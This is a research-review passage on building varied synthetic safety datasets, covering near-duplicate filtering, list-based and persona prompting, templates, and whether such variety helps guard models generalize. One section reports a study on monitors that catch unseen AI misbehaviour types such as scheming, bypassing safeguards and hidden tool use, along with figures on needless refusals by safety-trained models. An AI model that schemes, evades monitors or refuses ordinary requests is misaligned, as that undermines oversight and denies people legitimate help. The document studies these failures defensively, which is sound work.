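On Lingo and Chhajer's own score, the full system was not clearly better than plain prompting or rejection alone. The score multiplies an idea's estimated unusualness by its distance from the nearest earlier idea, then compares the last batch with the first. The full system retained 23.6% of its initial score on average and plain prompting retained 20.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rejection alone retained 26.1% in its single run.

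None of the subjects was a harm category. A generator asked for unsafe prompts might refuse when steered toward certain subtypes, and a test that asks for packaging ideas would not reveal this. Most of the comparisons on creative writing and exam questions also rest on one run.

#### The classifier test

Lingo and Chhajer also trained classifiers to predict each idea's category. They removed categories with fewer than 10 ideas, trained on 80% of the remaining ideas, and tested on the other 20%. In one comparison, they gave the methods the same number of categories. The table shows the resulting F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100%.

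| Subject | Plain prompting: training ideas | Plain prompting: F1 | Full system: training ideas | Full system: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Packaging | 245 | 17.1% | 152 | 19.3% |
| Creative writing | 356 | 13.2% | 90 | 14.2% |
| Exam questions | 355 | 83.8% | 54 | 12.7% |

For exam questions, a new run with a rejection threshold of 0.90 left 164 training examples, and F1 rose to 44.9%. Lingo and Chhajer conclude that the earlier, stricter filter had left too little training data.

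Rejection accounts for only a small part of the loss. At the stricter threshold, the system accepted 919 of 1,000 exam questions. Most of the loss occurred later, when the researchers dropped small categories and limited the number of categories. The generator had invented the category names, and a method that produces more varied ideas can scatter them among many small categories. A looser threshold did not help everywhere. In a packaging test without a limit on categories, F1 fell from 30.5% to 14.2% as the number of categories rose from 9 to 22.

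The scores also don't show which method produces better training data, because each classifier's test set came from the same method as its training set. When exam questions are repetitive, a test set may contain close copies of the training examples, which could help explain the 83.8%. A fair comparison would test all the classifiers on the same independent examples.

### When a near-duplicate has the opposite label

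Safety datasets often need pairs of prompts that look alike but deserve different responses. For example, one prompt might ask for help running a fake charity appeal, while another asks how donors can spot one. Both mention charities, donations and deception, so a filter may treat them as near-duplicates and delete one of them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* pairs its harmful subcategories with harmless counterparts that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the user's purpose, for example by taking a legal, historical or journalistic angle. Without any of these counterparts, a guard model could learn to rely on words such as "malware" and block legitimate questions.

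Research on negation suggests that embedding models can miss small but important changes in a text. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have highly similar embeddings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness "negation blindness." In a check with one embedding model, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that a correct answer was closer to its negation than to most of the other texts compared. This evidence is indirect, because a change of purpose is different from a negation.

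*Reflex-Guard* (2026) classifies prompts from their embeddings and reports that the embeddings reflect intent, not only keywords. But a classifier can learn to separate two embeddings that lie close together, whereas a near-duplicate filter only measures how similar they are. The same embeddings could therefore work well in a guard model and still cause a filter to delete useful pairs.

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, with and without harmless counterparts in the training data, and tested it on 1,539 pairs of harmful and harmless political prompts. Without the counterparts, the model wrongly refused 32.94% of the harmless prompts. With 4,986 counterparts added, that rate fell to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%.

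Another comparison makes it less likely that any harmless data would have had the same effect. Both versions of the model had already trained on about 5,000 general examples with compliant answers, yet adding harmless counterparts still reduced wrongful refusals on the paired test from 53.0% to 4.6%. But the rate stayed at 13.2% on XSTest, a general test with harmless prompts that sound unsafe. The benefit was therefore concentrated on prompts close to the boundary, which a similarity filter is also most likely to delete.

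### Filtering within labels

A simple remedy is to compare each candidate only with kept prompts that have the same label. The program would still reject the second of two near-identical requests for a false charity appeal, but it would not reject a question about spotting such appeals for resembling those requests. If the dataset also has subtype labels, filtering within each subtype would keep a common kind of fraud from displacing a rare one.

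Filtering near-duplicates within each label depends on correct labels. If the same harmful request appears twice, once with the wrong label, the filter would keep both copies and the model would train on contradictory examples. A developer can still search for similar prompts across labels, but should send the matches to a reviewer instead of deleting them automatically. The reviewer can keep the useful pairs and correct the labeling errors.

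Filtering harmful and harmless prompts separately can also break up pairs. If the program deletes a harmful prompt because it resembles another harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart is left without a match. To avoid this, a developer can give both prompts a shared identifier and delete a pair only when both prompts closely resemble those in another pair. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses such identifiers and also keeps both prompts of a pair together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the model could score well on the test by recognizing a topic from training instead of judging the user's purpose.

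Uppaal and colleagues included four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt in their benchmark to test whether small changes in wording affect a model's answers. They added the paraphrases after running the ROUGE-L filter so that it couldn't remove them.

Even a dataset without near-duplicates can contain a pattern that reveals the label. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project on guard models for Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier work showing that synthetic safety data often phrases safe examples as questions and harmful ones as commands. A guard model trained on such data could learn to judge the sentence form instead of the content. The project's developers trained a simple classifier that ignores word order and removed examples whose labels it could predict with confidence. This reduced the dataset from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language without changing the balance of labels.

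## Can a different request or a different generator give more variety?

A near-duplicate filter can only choose among prompts the generator has already written. To get more prompts about charity fraud, a developer has to make the generator more likely to write them. The developer can ask in a different way, add outside material to each request, or switch to a generator with different training.

### Asking for several prompts at once

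Asking for five different kinds of fraud in each call, rather than a single fraud prompt, limits repetition because phishing can be only one of the five. In the invented fraud example, phishing falls from 30% of the prompts to at most 20%, and the three most common subtypes together fall from 75% to at most 60%.

Rare subtypes gain less. Suppose the three common subtypes always take three of the five places in each list, and the generator draws the other two in proportion to the remaining probabilities. Charity fraud then has about a 3.4% chance of appearing in a list, so 200 lists would contain about 7 charity fraud prompts, compared with 4 from 1,000 separate calls.

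Verbalized sampling also asks the model to estimate the probability of each item in its list. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to get around typicality bias. They reason that a collapsed model returns the most typical response to any request. By this reasoning, a request for one joke gets a stock joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities gets a varied set, which should resemble the range of jokes in the model's pre-training text. The model writes the probabilities as part of its text, so they may differ from the ones it uses to choose words.

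Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of request on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers. For poems, stories and jokes, they collected 30 outputs per topic, with the list methods returning five per call, and scored variety by mean pairwise distance. They also asked 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state. They collected 100 answers per question, with the list methods returning 20 per call.

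| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Correct answers covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One output per call | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% | 10% |
| One output per turn of a conversation | 14.9% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 51% |
| Plain list | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% | 64% |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% | 67% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 23.2% | 36.0% | 62.8% | 71% |

Most of the improvement from verbalized sampling came from asking for a list. A plain list achieved 59% to 89% of the gain on the writing tasks and about 95% on the questions. Human raters also found the outputs of verbalized sampling more varied than plain lists, though the difference was small for jokes. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, jokes scored 3.01 with verbalized sampling and 2.93 with plain lists, while poems scored 2.39 and 2.07.

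*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers within 100 responses when asked for all of them. Adding probabilities to that request lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2% but slightly raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 92.4% to 93.8%. With the original instruction from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o covered only 77.6%. The wording of the instruction can apparently matter more than whether it mentions probabilities.

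#### Lists can collapse too

Asking for a list prevents repetition within a call, but separate calls may still return similar lists. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it answered "California" in 95 of 100 separate calls and named only two states in total. With verbalized sampling, each call returned 20 answers, California appeared five times, and the answers covered 20 states. Five calls that all listed the same 20 states would produce this result.

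Requesting the lists one after another in the same conversation helps because the model's input then includes the earlier lists. For Claude 4 Sonnet, this raised average coverage across the 40 questions from 61% to 80%. Longer lists can also increase coverage per call, but Zhang and colleagues found that poem quality generally fell as they raised the number of poems per call from 1 to 20.

#### Should the developer use the stated probabilities?

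In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked models to list all the states, with or without a probability for each. GPT-4.1's plain list named the states equally often, so its KL divergence from an even distribution was zero. The probabilities it stated were uneven and closer to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.44 for the plain list).

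Matching the web text helps simulate what people typically say, but in a safety dataset it could make phishing dominate again. A developer who wants even coverage should therefore give every listed subtype the same quota and ignore the probabilities.

Mentioning probabilities in the request may still help. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for outputs with probabilities below a chosen limit, and variety generally increased as they lowered the limit from 1 to 0.001. A developer could ask for low-probability kinds of fraud, then check that the results are real subtypes and not odd scenarios.

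### Results on training data and refusals

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether verbalized sampling produces more useful training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions per method, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on each set. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training on the questions from GPT-4.1.

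| Model trained on the questions | Before training | One question per call | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 26.1% | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.5% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.7% | 34.5% | 42.1% | 45.5% |

Questions from separate calls lowered the accuracy of two of the three models. Verbalized sampling beat the plain list by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points with GPT-4.1, but by only 0.3 to 1.6 points with Gemini. Accuracy measures variety only indirectly, since the methods may also have produced questions that differed in difficulty or quality.

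A second experiment is closer to safety data because the generator had to write something its training discourages. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to 50 school mathematics problems. With separate calls, only 34% of the solutions were wrong as requested, and 18% of all responses gave a new wrong answer. Asking for a plain list raised these figures to 65% and 41%, and verbalized sampling raised them to 74% and 50%. The embedding-based variety score was 0.15 for both the plain list and verbalized sampling, so it did not reflect the difference in the number of distinct wrong answers.

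The safety evaluation tested whether verbalized sampling makes models more willing to answer harmful requests. Across six models and 353 requests, the average refusal rate was 98.2% with ordinary prompting and 97.5% with verbalized sampling, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that verbalized sampling is unlikely to fill the gaps left in a safety dataset when the generator refuses to write about a subtype. The evaluation did not measure the variety of unsafe prompts.

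### An ablation on test seeds

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the multi-turn version for safety testing in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, a study of AI agents that operate a computer. A language model wrote the starting points, or seeds, for their tests. To see how much the method added to variety, they compared it with independent calls that each produced one seed, using four generators and sets of 5 to 50 seeds.

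The table shows averages over the set sizes. Strategy entropy measures how evenly the seeds are spread over a fixed list of test strategies, so it is closer than self-BLEU to a count of subtypes. A lower self-BLEU score means less repetition.

| Generator | Self-BLEU, separate calls | Self-BLEU, multi-turn method | Strategy entropy, separate calls | Strategy entropy, multi-turn method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
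| o4-mini | 0.473 | 0.258 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.563 | 0.472 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.431 | 0.391 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.539 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 1.84 |

Wording became more varied with every generator. The spread of strategies widened with three of them, most of all with Claude 4.5 Opus. If the entropies use natural logarithms, Opus's spread rose from the equivalent of 2.4 equally common strategies to 6.3. GPT-5's seeds had no wider range of strategies.

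The comparison can't isolate the effect of the probabilities, because the multi-turn method also asks for several seeds at once and keeps earlier ones in the model's input. In Zhang and colleagues' results, asking for a list accounted for most of the gain, and the same may be true here.

### Letting a program make the choice

A developer can have a program choose part of each prompt at random instead of asking the generator to vary its output. The generator then writes about whatever the program selected, even if it would have been unlikely to produce that on its own.

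*Lost in the Request* (2026) used a model to rewrite requests to email assistants. When the model wrote one rewrite per call, it kept using the same opening, so the paper switched to six candidates per call, each with a different framing from a menu. After some automatic checks, a program chose the candidate whose opening words it had kept least often so far. The same procedure could break up stock openings in harm prompts, but a menu of framings changes only how a request sounds, so the menu would have to list subtypes of harm to vary those too.

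#### Personas

A persona is a description of the person who is supposed to be writing. It can change the subtype as well as the style, because different people plausibly ask about different things:

P(subtype) = Σ P(persona) × P(subtype | persona)

Suppose 5% of the personas are charity treasurers and 20% of their prompts concern charity fraud, while the rate for all other personas stays at 0.4%. The overall share rises to 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.004, or about 1.4%, which gives 14 prompts in 1,000 instead of 4. If every persona leads to phishing, the dataset gains new scenarios but no new kinds of harm.

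In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee and colleagues used personas to generate harmful comments on Reddit threads. GPT-4o wrote profiles with a biography, interests and typical comment length, based partly on names drawn at random from a list of 30,472 Reddit communities. A program then paired each profile at random with a harmful strategy from a fixed list. One version of the experiment used six trolling strategies and another used four categories of abuse.

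GPT-4o then classified the type of harm in each comment. The table shows the entropy of those types.

| Generator | Trolling, no persona | Trolling, with persona | Abuse, no persona | Abuse, with persona |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2.25 | 2.70 | 1.28 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 2.60 | 2.77 | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 2.77 | 0.27 | 1.86 |

Entropy rose in all six comparisons, but the assigned strategies probably explain much of the increase. Assigning harmful strategies at random will spread the types of harm even if the biographies contribute nothing. Lee and colleagues also tested the biographies and the strategies separately on three threads, with 100 comments per thread. Each alone spread the embeddings more widely, so the biographies did add some variety of meaning, though not necessarily new types of harm.

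GPT-4o's large gain in the abuse setting, from 0.27 to 1.86, partly reflects fewer refusals. Without personas, it tended to refuse and used only 152 different words. The ratio of different words to total words was misleading here, since it was higher without personas (0.367) than with them (0.056).

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list may miss new harmful strategies. A persona pipeline for fraud could likewise miss grant fraud if its list left it out. The study also generated comments, and people who post abuse may differ from people who ask an AI system for help with fraud.

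#### Intermediate texts

In the SAGE-RT pipeline by Kumar and colleagues, a model first writes longer texts in several formats for each leaf of the taxonomy, and the pipeline then extracts prompts from those texts. A longer text has to include particular people, places and circumstances, so the prompts can draw on more details than the leaf's name provides.

Prompts written from the same text share its details, so 180 prompts from 20 texts per leaf do not give the developer 180 independent choices of scenario. If 14 of the 20 texts on charity fraud describe disaster appeals, about 126 of the 180 prompts probably will too. The intermediate step can add detail and vary the phrasing, but the model can still collapse onto a few scenarios when it writes the texts.

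### Templates with slots

Templates can produce very large datasets with little repetition in the details. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag built a dataset called MSafeTemp from existing harmful prompts, or seeds. A model put labeled slots in place of the words that made each seed harmful, then wrote two paraphrases of the template. It filled the slots in each of the three versions five times, which gave up to 15 harmful variants per seed in each language. Other models checked the results.

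This process turned 2,500 seeds from the WildGuardMix dataset into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, including harmless counterparts and versions adapted to local cultures. A separate test set grew from 200 HarmBench prompts to 216,486 in 60 languages.

The generator showed little sign of collapse when it filled the slots. Within the variants of one HarmBench template, a slot received an average of 4.80 different entities in 4.90 fills. Harmful slots received more than 2.8 million distinct entities in total, about 70% of all fills, compared with 94% for harmless prompts. No entity accounted for more than 1% of the harmful fills in any language, and variety did not differ significantly between languages with many digital resources and those with few.

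The drop from 98% within a template to about 70% overall suggests that many repeats occur across templates. Repetition was concentrated in narrow slots, such as the name of a software vulnerability, where a few famous examples fit best. Slots for local references also repeated entities because each language had a limited, curated pool. Neuwinger and colleagues found that further paraphrases and fills brought diminishing gains in variety and quality.

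These MSafeTemp results show that a generator can produce varied fills when it is given a specific slot and asked for several. Quality also remained fairly good. In 600 judgments covering 11 languages, human raters gave the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels, but with only 65% of the harmless ones.

Filling a template's slots with varied values doesn't add subtypes that the seeds lack. A phishing template can be filled with the names of hundreds of banks and shops without producing a prompt about grant fraud. A slot might occasionally allow a shift to a neighboring subtype, but the checks discouraged this by requiring each variant to preserve the seed's harmful intent.

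Templates also preserve any imbalance among the seeds. If 100 seeds are about phishing and one is about charity fraud, 15 variants of each seed in each of 44 languages would produce up to 66,000 prompts about phishing and 660 about charity fraud. A developer should therefore check the seeds against a taxonomy and write any that are missing before generating variants.

Quality-diversity search can combine several of these ideas. It divides possible prompts into cells by features such as subtype and phrasing, repeatedly alters existing prompts, and keeps the best one found for each cell.

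### Using a base model

A base model has not gone through post-training, so it has not lost any variety at that stage. The questions from Gopher and the base-model stories in the study by Springer and colleagues were comparatively varied.

A base model is harder to use because it continues text instead of following instructions. A developer usually has to show it examples and discard more unusable output. Olmo 3's base model also wrote much weaker stories than the post-trained versions.

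The examples can also narrow the output, as may have happened with AdvBench, whose generator imitated handwritten requests. A possible compromise is to have a base model propose subtypes and an instruction-following model write the prompts. Proposing subtypes requires variety more than polish, and a person can quickly remove unsuitable entries from the list.

### Retraining the generator

#### Fine-tuning on varied examples

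A developer with enough good examples can fine-tune the generator to match their distribution. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han measure this with the collision ratio:

collision ratio = probability that two model outputs match / probability that two target outputs match

A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than its target. For exact matches, each probability is the sum of the squared shares, as in the inverse Simpson measure. In the fraud example, the probability that two prompts concern the same subtype is 0.199, compared with 0.05 for an even spread over 20 subtypes, so the ratio is about 4.

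The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers from three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller datasets could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but early in training its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22.

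They also trained the models on human solutions to programming problems. Before training, the two Qwen models' solutions were more varied than people's, and the two Gemma models' solutions were less varied. Training moved all four models closer to the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of the model and the target can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A close enough fit must therefore restore variety, but the bound is loose. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.05 would require a KL divergence of no more than 0.0025.

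The main limitation of fine-tuning for safety data is that the developer needs examples that already cover the subtypes evenly, because a generator fine-tuned on a phishing-heavy dataset would write mostly about phishing. A developer who already has 3,000 evenly distributed examples may have less need for a generator. The survey task was also simpler than writing prompts, since the models chose among listed answers.

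#### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high-scoring outputs and can concentrate on one of them. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to produce each output *x* with a probability proportional to its reward *R*(*x*):

P(*x*) = *R*(*x*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. If 20 kinds of fraud earned equal rewards, each would have a probability of 5%. The network builds an output step by step, and one way to train it is to minimize

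[log *Z* + log P(*x*) − log *R*(*x*)]²

When this loss is zero for every output, *Z* × P(*x*) equals *R*(*x*), so each output's probability is proportional to its reward, as intended. The network learns an estimate of *Z* during training, because adding up the rewards of all possible outputs would take too long.

Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, used a GFlowNet to plan tutoring and emotional-support conversations. The GFlowNet chose who would speak and the kind of move in each turn, such as giving a hint, and a language model then wrote the text. The researchers compared this method with a planner trained on the same reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a language model that wrote whole conversations by itself.

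The score measures how far the pattern of moves differed from real conversations, with 0 meaning no difference. When GPT-5.6-terra wrote the text for tutoring, the score was 0.145 with the GFlowNet, 0.267 with reinforcement learning, and 0.367 with the language model alone. Two sets of real conversations differed by 0.063. The GFlowNet also came closest to real conversations for emotional support. Because the GFlowNet and reinforcement learning planners used the same reward, the gap between their tutoring scores is good evidence that the training objective made a difference.

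These scores describe the planned moves, and the researchers did not test whether the written text followed the plan. A classifier could easily tell the finished conversations from real ones. The reward also favored patterns common in real data, so the same setup trained on real fraud reports could reproduce the dominance of phishing. A developer who already has a list of 20 subtypes can get an even spread by picking from it at random. A GFlowNet is more useful when there are too many possible combinations to list.

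Other methods train a model to take an extra input that selects the kind of answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses explicit tokens for this during reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) lets the user choose which of several correct modes a model samples, and reports that this preserved variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. For harm prompts, naming the subtype in the request offers similar control without retraining, if the developer knows which subtypes to name.

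### Can prompting undo a loss caused by training?

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety in Olmo 3 to its trained weights and concluded that changes made at inference time, when the model is generating text, cannot fix the loss on their own. Zhang and colleagues, however, present verbalized sampling as an inference-time remedy. In their experiment with Tülu 3, the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, and after preference training it scored nearly three times as high as direct requests.

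Karouzos and colleagues compared independent answers to the same request, with and without step-by-step reasoning, while Zhang and colleagues changed the request itself. Both results can be true because a model can have a narrow distribution of answers to "write a fraud prompt" and still be able to list 20 kinds of fraud. The experiment in which Ma and colleagues supplied the missing topics by name is consistent with this explanation.

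The measurements also differ in whether they can detect repetition across calls. Suppose a generator returns the same list of five equally different poems in six calls. Only five of the 30 poems are distinct, but their mean pairwise distance is still 83% of what it would be for 30 equally different poems. A high score for verbalized sampling therefore doesn't show that further calls produce new ideas. The repeated lists of US states suggest that they sometimes don't, which supports Karouzos and colleagues' view that the underlying narrowness remains.

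Developers need to know how many subtypes end up in the dataset, whether or not the model's weights have changed. Neither study measured this for harm prompts. Researchers could test it directly by repeatedly asking the Olmo 3 versions from each training stage for lists of fraud subtypes and counting how many entries of an independent taxonomy appear. If the post-trained versions eventually produced as many entries as the base model, a different request would be enough to recover the lost variety. If they leveled off at fewer entries, the developer would need outside material or a different generator to cover the rest.

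## Does more variety within a category make the trained model safer?

Filling the gaps in a fraud dataset takes extra model calls, a taxonomy and some expert time, so it is worthwhile only if the trained model handles fraud better. The usual argument for doing it is that a model trained on a few subtypes learns their surface cues, such as the bank names and login links in phishing prompts, rather than what makes a request fraudulent. It would miss a request about charity fraud, which has none of those cues, and might refuse a harmless question about online banking.

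No published experiment seems to test this directly with subtypes of a single harm category. The closest studies use broader categories, model responses or subjects other than safety.

### How far narrow training carries over

Some evidence supports the idea about surface cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that when safety training makes models refuse harmless requests, the cues behind the refusals are close in meaning to the fine-tuning prompts. Harmless examples built from the same cues gave a better balance between safety and needless refusals than general harmless data did.

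Refusal can spread beyond the subject of the training data. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a way to edit a model's weights so that it refuses requests in one group of harms, such as crime or hate. On SORRY-Bench, the edited models also tended to refuse requests in neighboring groups of harms.

López-Ávila and colleagues saw an even larger effect when they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts and nothing else. The average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before training, so much of the apparent transfer may come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Classifiers can also generalize too broadly. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that a model trained only to detect cyberattacks began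 to flag chemical harm and misinformation too.

Narrow data can lead a model to miss harms or to refuse needlessly, and a test that measures only one of these errors could make the data look better than it is.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test would compare two training sets that differ only in their number of subtypes. In the invented example, a researcher could set aside five of the 20 kinds of fraud for testing. One model would train on 1,000 prompts about three of the remaining 15 kinds, and the other on 1,000 prompts spread over all 15, or about 67 per kind. Both sets would come from the same generator, pass the same quality checks and have equally varied wording, and both models would also train on the same harmless prompts.

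The researcher would then measure how often each model misses harmful prompts about the five unseen kinds, and how often it refuses harmless prompts on the same subjects. The researcher would need to repeat the test several times with different kinds set aside, because a narrow set has an advantage if it happens to include a kind similar to an unseen one.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, shows why tests of prompt variety have to keep the proportions of the rest of the training mix fixed. The model's developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 but kept the same amount of general data. The general share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Without the figures for the mix, a reader might have attributed the increase in refusals to the added harmful prompts themselves.

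No existing study meets all of these conditions. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which compares ways to choose safety examples for fine-tuning, leaves subcategories within harm types to future work. Lingo and Chhajer tested each classifier on data generated by the same method as its training data.

### Tests on kinds left out of training

The closest test on held-out data used activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognize high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each concept had four to six test sets, which Checkervarty treated as separate kinds of data. Language models wrote training conversations for each kind.

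Checkervarty then removed one kind at a time from the training data and measured how well a probe still recognized it. Scores are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, "gain kept" is the improvement from training without the tested kind, as a share of the improvement from training with all kinds. "Transfer" is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. All figures are medians.

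| Concept | Gain kept, generated data | Gain kept, real data | Transfer, generated data | Transfer, real data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High stakes | 95% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | about 67% | 51% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

How much variety helped depended on the concept. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation learned most of what it needed for the others, while the kinds of instruction failure had much less in common. Harmful replies fell in between, but their four kinds differ mainly in the source and form of the conversations, not in the type of harm. The result therefore doesn't show how much a model trained on phishing prompts would learn about charity fraud.

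A developer could use generated data alone to measure whether training on one subtype of fraud carries over to another. They could train a small classifier on phishing prompts and harmless prompts, then test it on charity fraud prompts. A low score would mean that the dataset needs both subtypes.

Probes needed a median of only 7 to 11 generated examples of the right kind to achieve half of the possible improvement, whichever concept the examples belonged to. The uneven generator in the fraud example would produce about four charity fraud prompts out of 1,000, too few to achieve even that. The 300th phishing prompt would probably add very little. A guard model may need more examples than a probe, but the first few dozen prompts about a neglected subtype are likely to be the most valuable.

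#### Guard models and unseen failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models transferred less well. Existing guard models may already have been trained on every known type of failure, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out seven types of misbehavior by AI assistants. They set each model's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

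A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations similar to its training data, but an average of only 31% across the seven unseen types. (The average of 38.8% in the paper includes the familiar type.)

Feng and colleagues then added some of the missing types to the training data, but never the type being tested. For "any of six models" in the table, a conversation counts as caught if at least one of six guard models, each trained on one additional type, flagged it. "One broad model" is a single guard model trained on all six additional types.

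| Unseen type | Original training data | Any of six models | One broad model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attempts to bypass safeguards | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Deception about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling behavior | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
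| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The broad model beat the original on every type. Some of that improvement comes from similarities between types, such as the two kinds of deception about tools. The six separate models benefit from the same similarities, so any advantage the broad model has over them should come from learning from several types at once. That advantage was large for scheming and hidden tool use but small or negative for the other types, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

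This comparison may underrate breadth. If each of the six models flags 1% of safe conversations, together they can flag up to 6%, so they had more chances than the broad model to catch unsafe ones. But the broad model also had more training data than the original, so variety was not the only difference between those two.

In the same study, Feng and colleagues combined a guard model with a detector of unfamiliar text. The pair wrongly flagged 98.4% of safe conversations in Swahili, but adding 20 such conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%.

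### Changing the variety of the training data

#### Wording and intent in TRIDENT

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of safety prompts while keeping the dataset size fixed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 harmful prompts with safe responses. In one version, a language model had rewritten the prompts in simpler vocabulary but kept their intent. In another, the researchers chose prompts whose wording overlapped heavily, as measured by high self-BLEU scores.

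The table shows the share of test requests that drew an answer with the worst possible rating for harm, averaged over seven test sets.

| Training data | Most harmful answers |
|---|---:|
| No safety training | 26.9% |
| Prompts with overlapping wording | 19.1% |
| Prompts in simpler vocabulary | 19.0% |
| Original, more varied prompts | 12.3% |

Varied wording roughly doubled the benefit of the training. The version rewritten in simpler vocabulary is better evidence for this than the version made by choosing prompts with overlapping wording, because that choice probably also reduced the number of subtypes. But the rewriting may have made the prompts less natural, and these scores don't count needless refusals.

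To test variety of intent, Wu and colleagues trained one model on prompts from two harm categories and another on prompts from 14. They kept the prompts in both sets between 20 and 50 tokens long to limit differences in wording. Both models became safer overall. The two-category model did somewhat better than the other in its own categories and worse in the rest.

The 14 categories are broad ones, such as violent crime and defamation, so the experiment tests variety across categories rather than within one. The broad model was also trained on every category in the test, so its results show the benefit of including a harm in training, but not whether a model trained on many harms handles a new one better.

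#### Detectors trained on steered responses

Deshpande and colleagues examined how the variety of synthetic responses, not prompts, affects safety detectors for unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They produced faulty responses with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push its writing toward a chosen trait. Stronger steering usually made the fault more obvious but left the responses less coherent and less varied.

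For each fault, the faulty responses in an existing training set were replaced with an equal number of steered ones, and the good responses were left unchanged. A detector fine-tuned on this data was compared with one trained on faulty responses from ordinary prompting. The best steered data beat prompting on three of the four faults, but only 41 of the 136 steering configurations beat prompting.

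Those 41 successes came from two experiments. The main one had 29 successes in 112 runs: 19 for unfaithfulness, 8 for sycophancy, 2 for hallucination and none for toxicity. The other 12 came from 24 runs on unfaithfulness in which the researchers steered only one layer of the model.

Deshpande and colleagues looked for a score that would predict which data makes a good detector. Steering success alone, meaning how clearly the responses showed the fault, was a poor guide and correlated negatively with performance. They recommend the harmonic mean of success (*S*), coherence (*C*) and diversity (*D*), after rescaling each to a range from 0 to 1:

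combined score = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*)

A low value on any one of the three pulls this score down sharply. With values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the combined score is about 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63.

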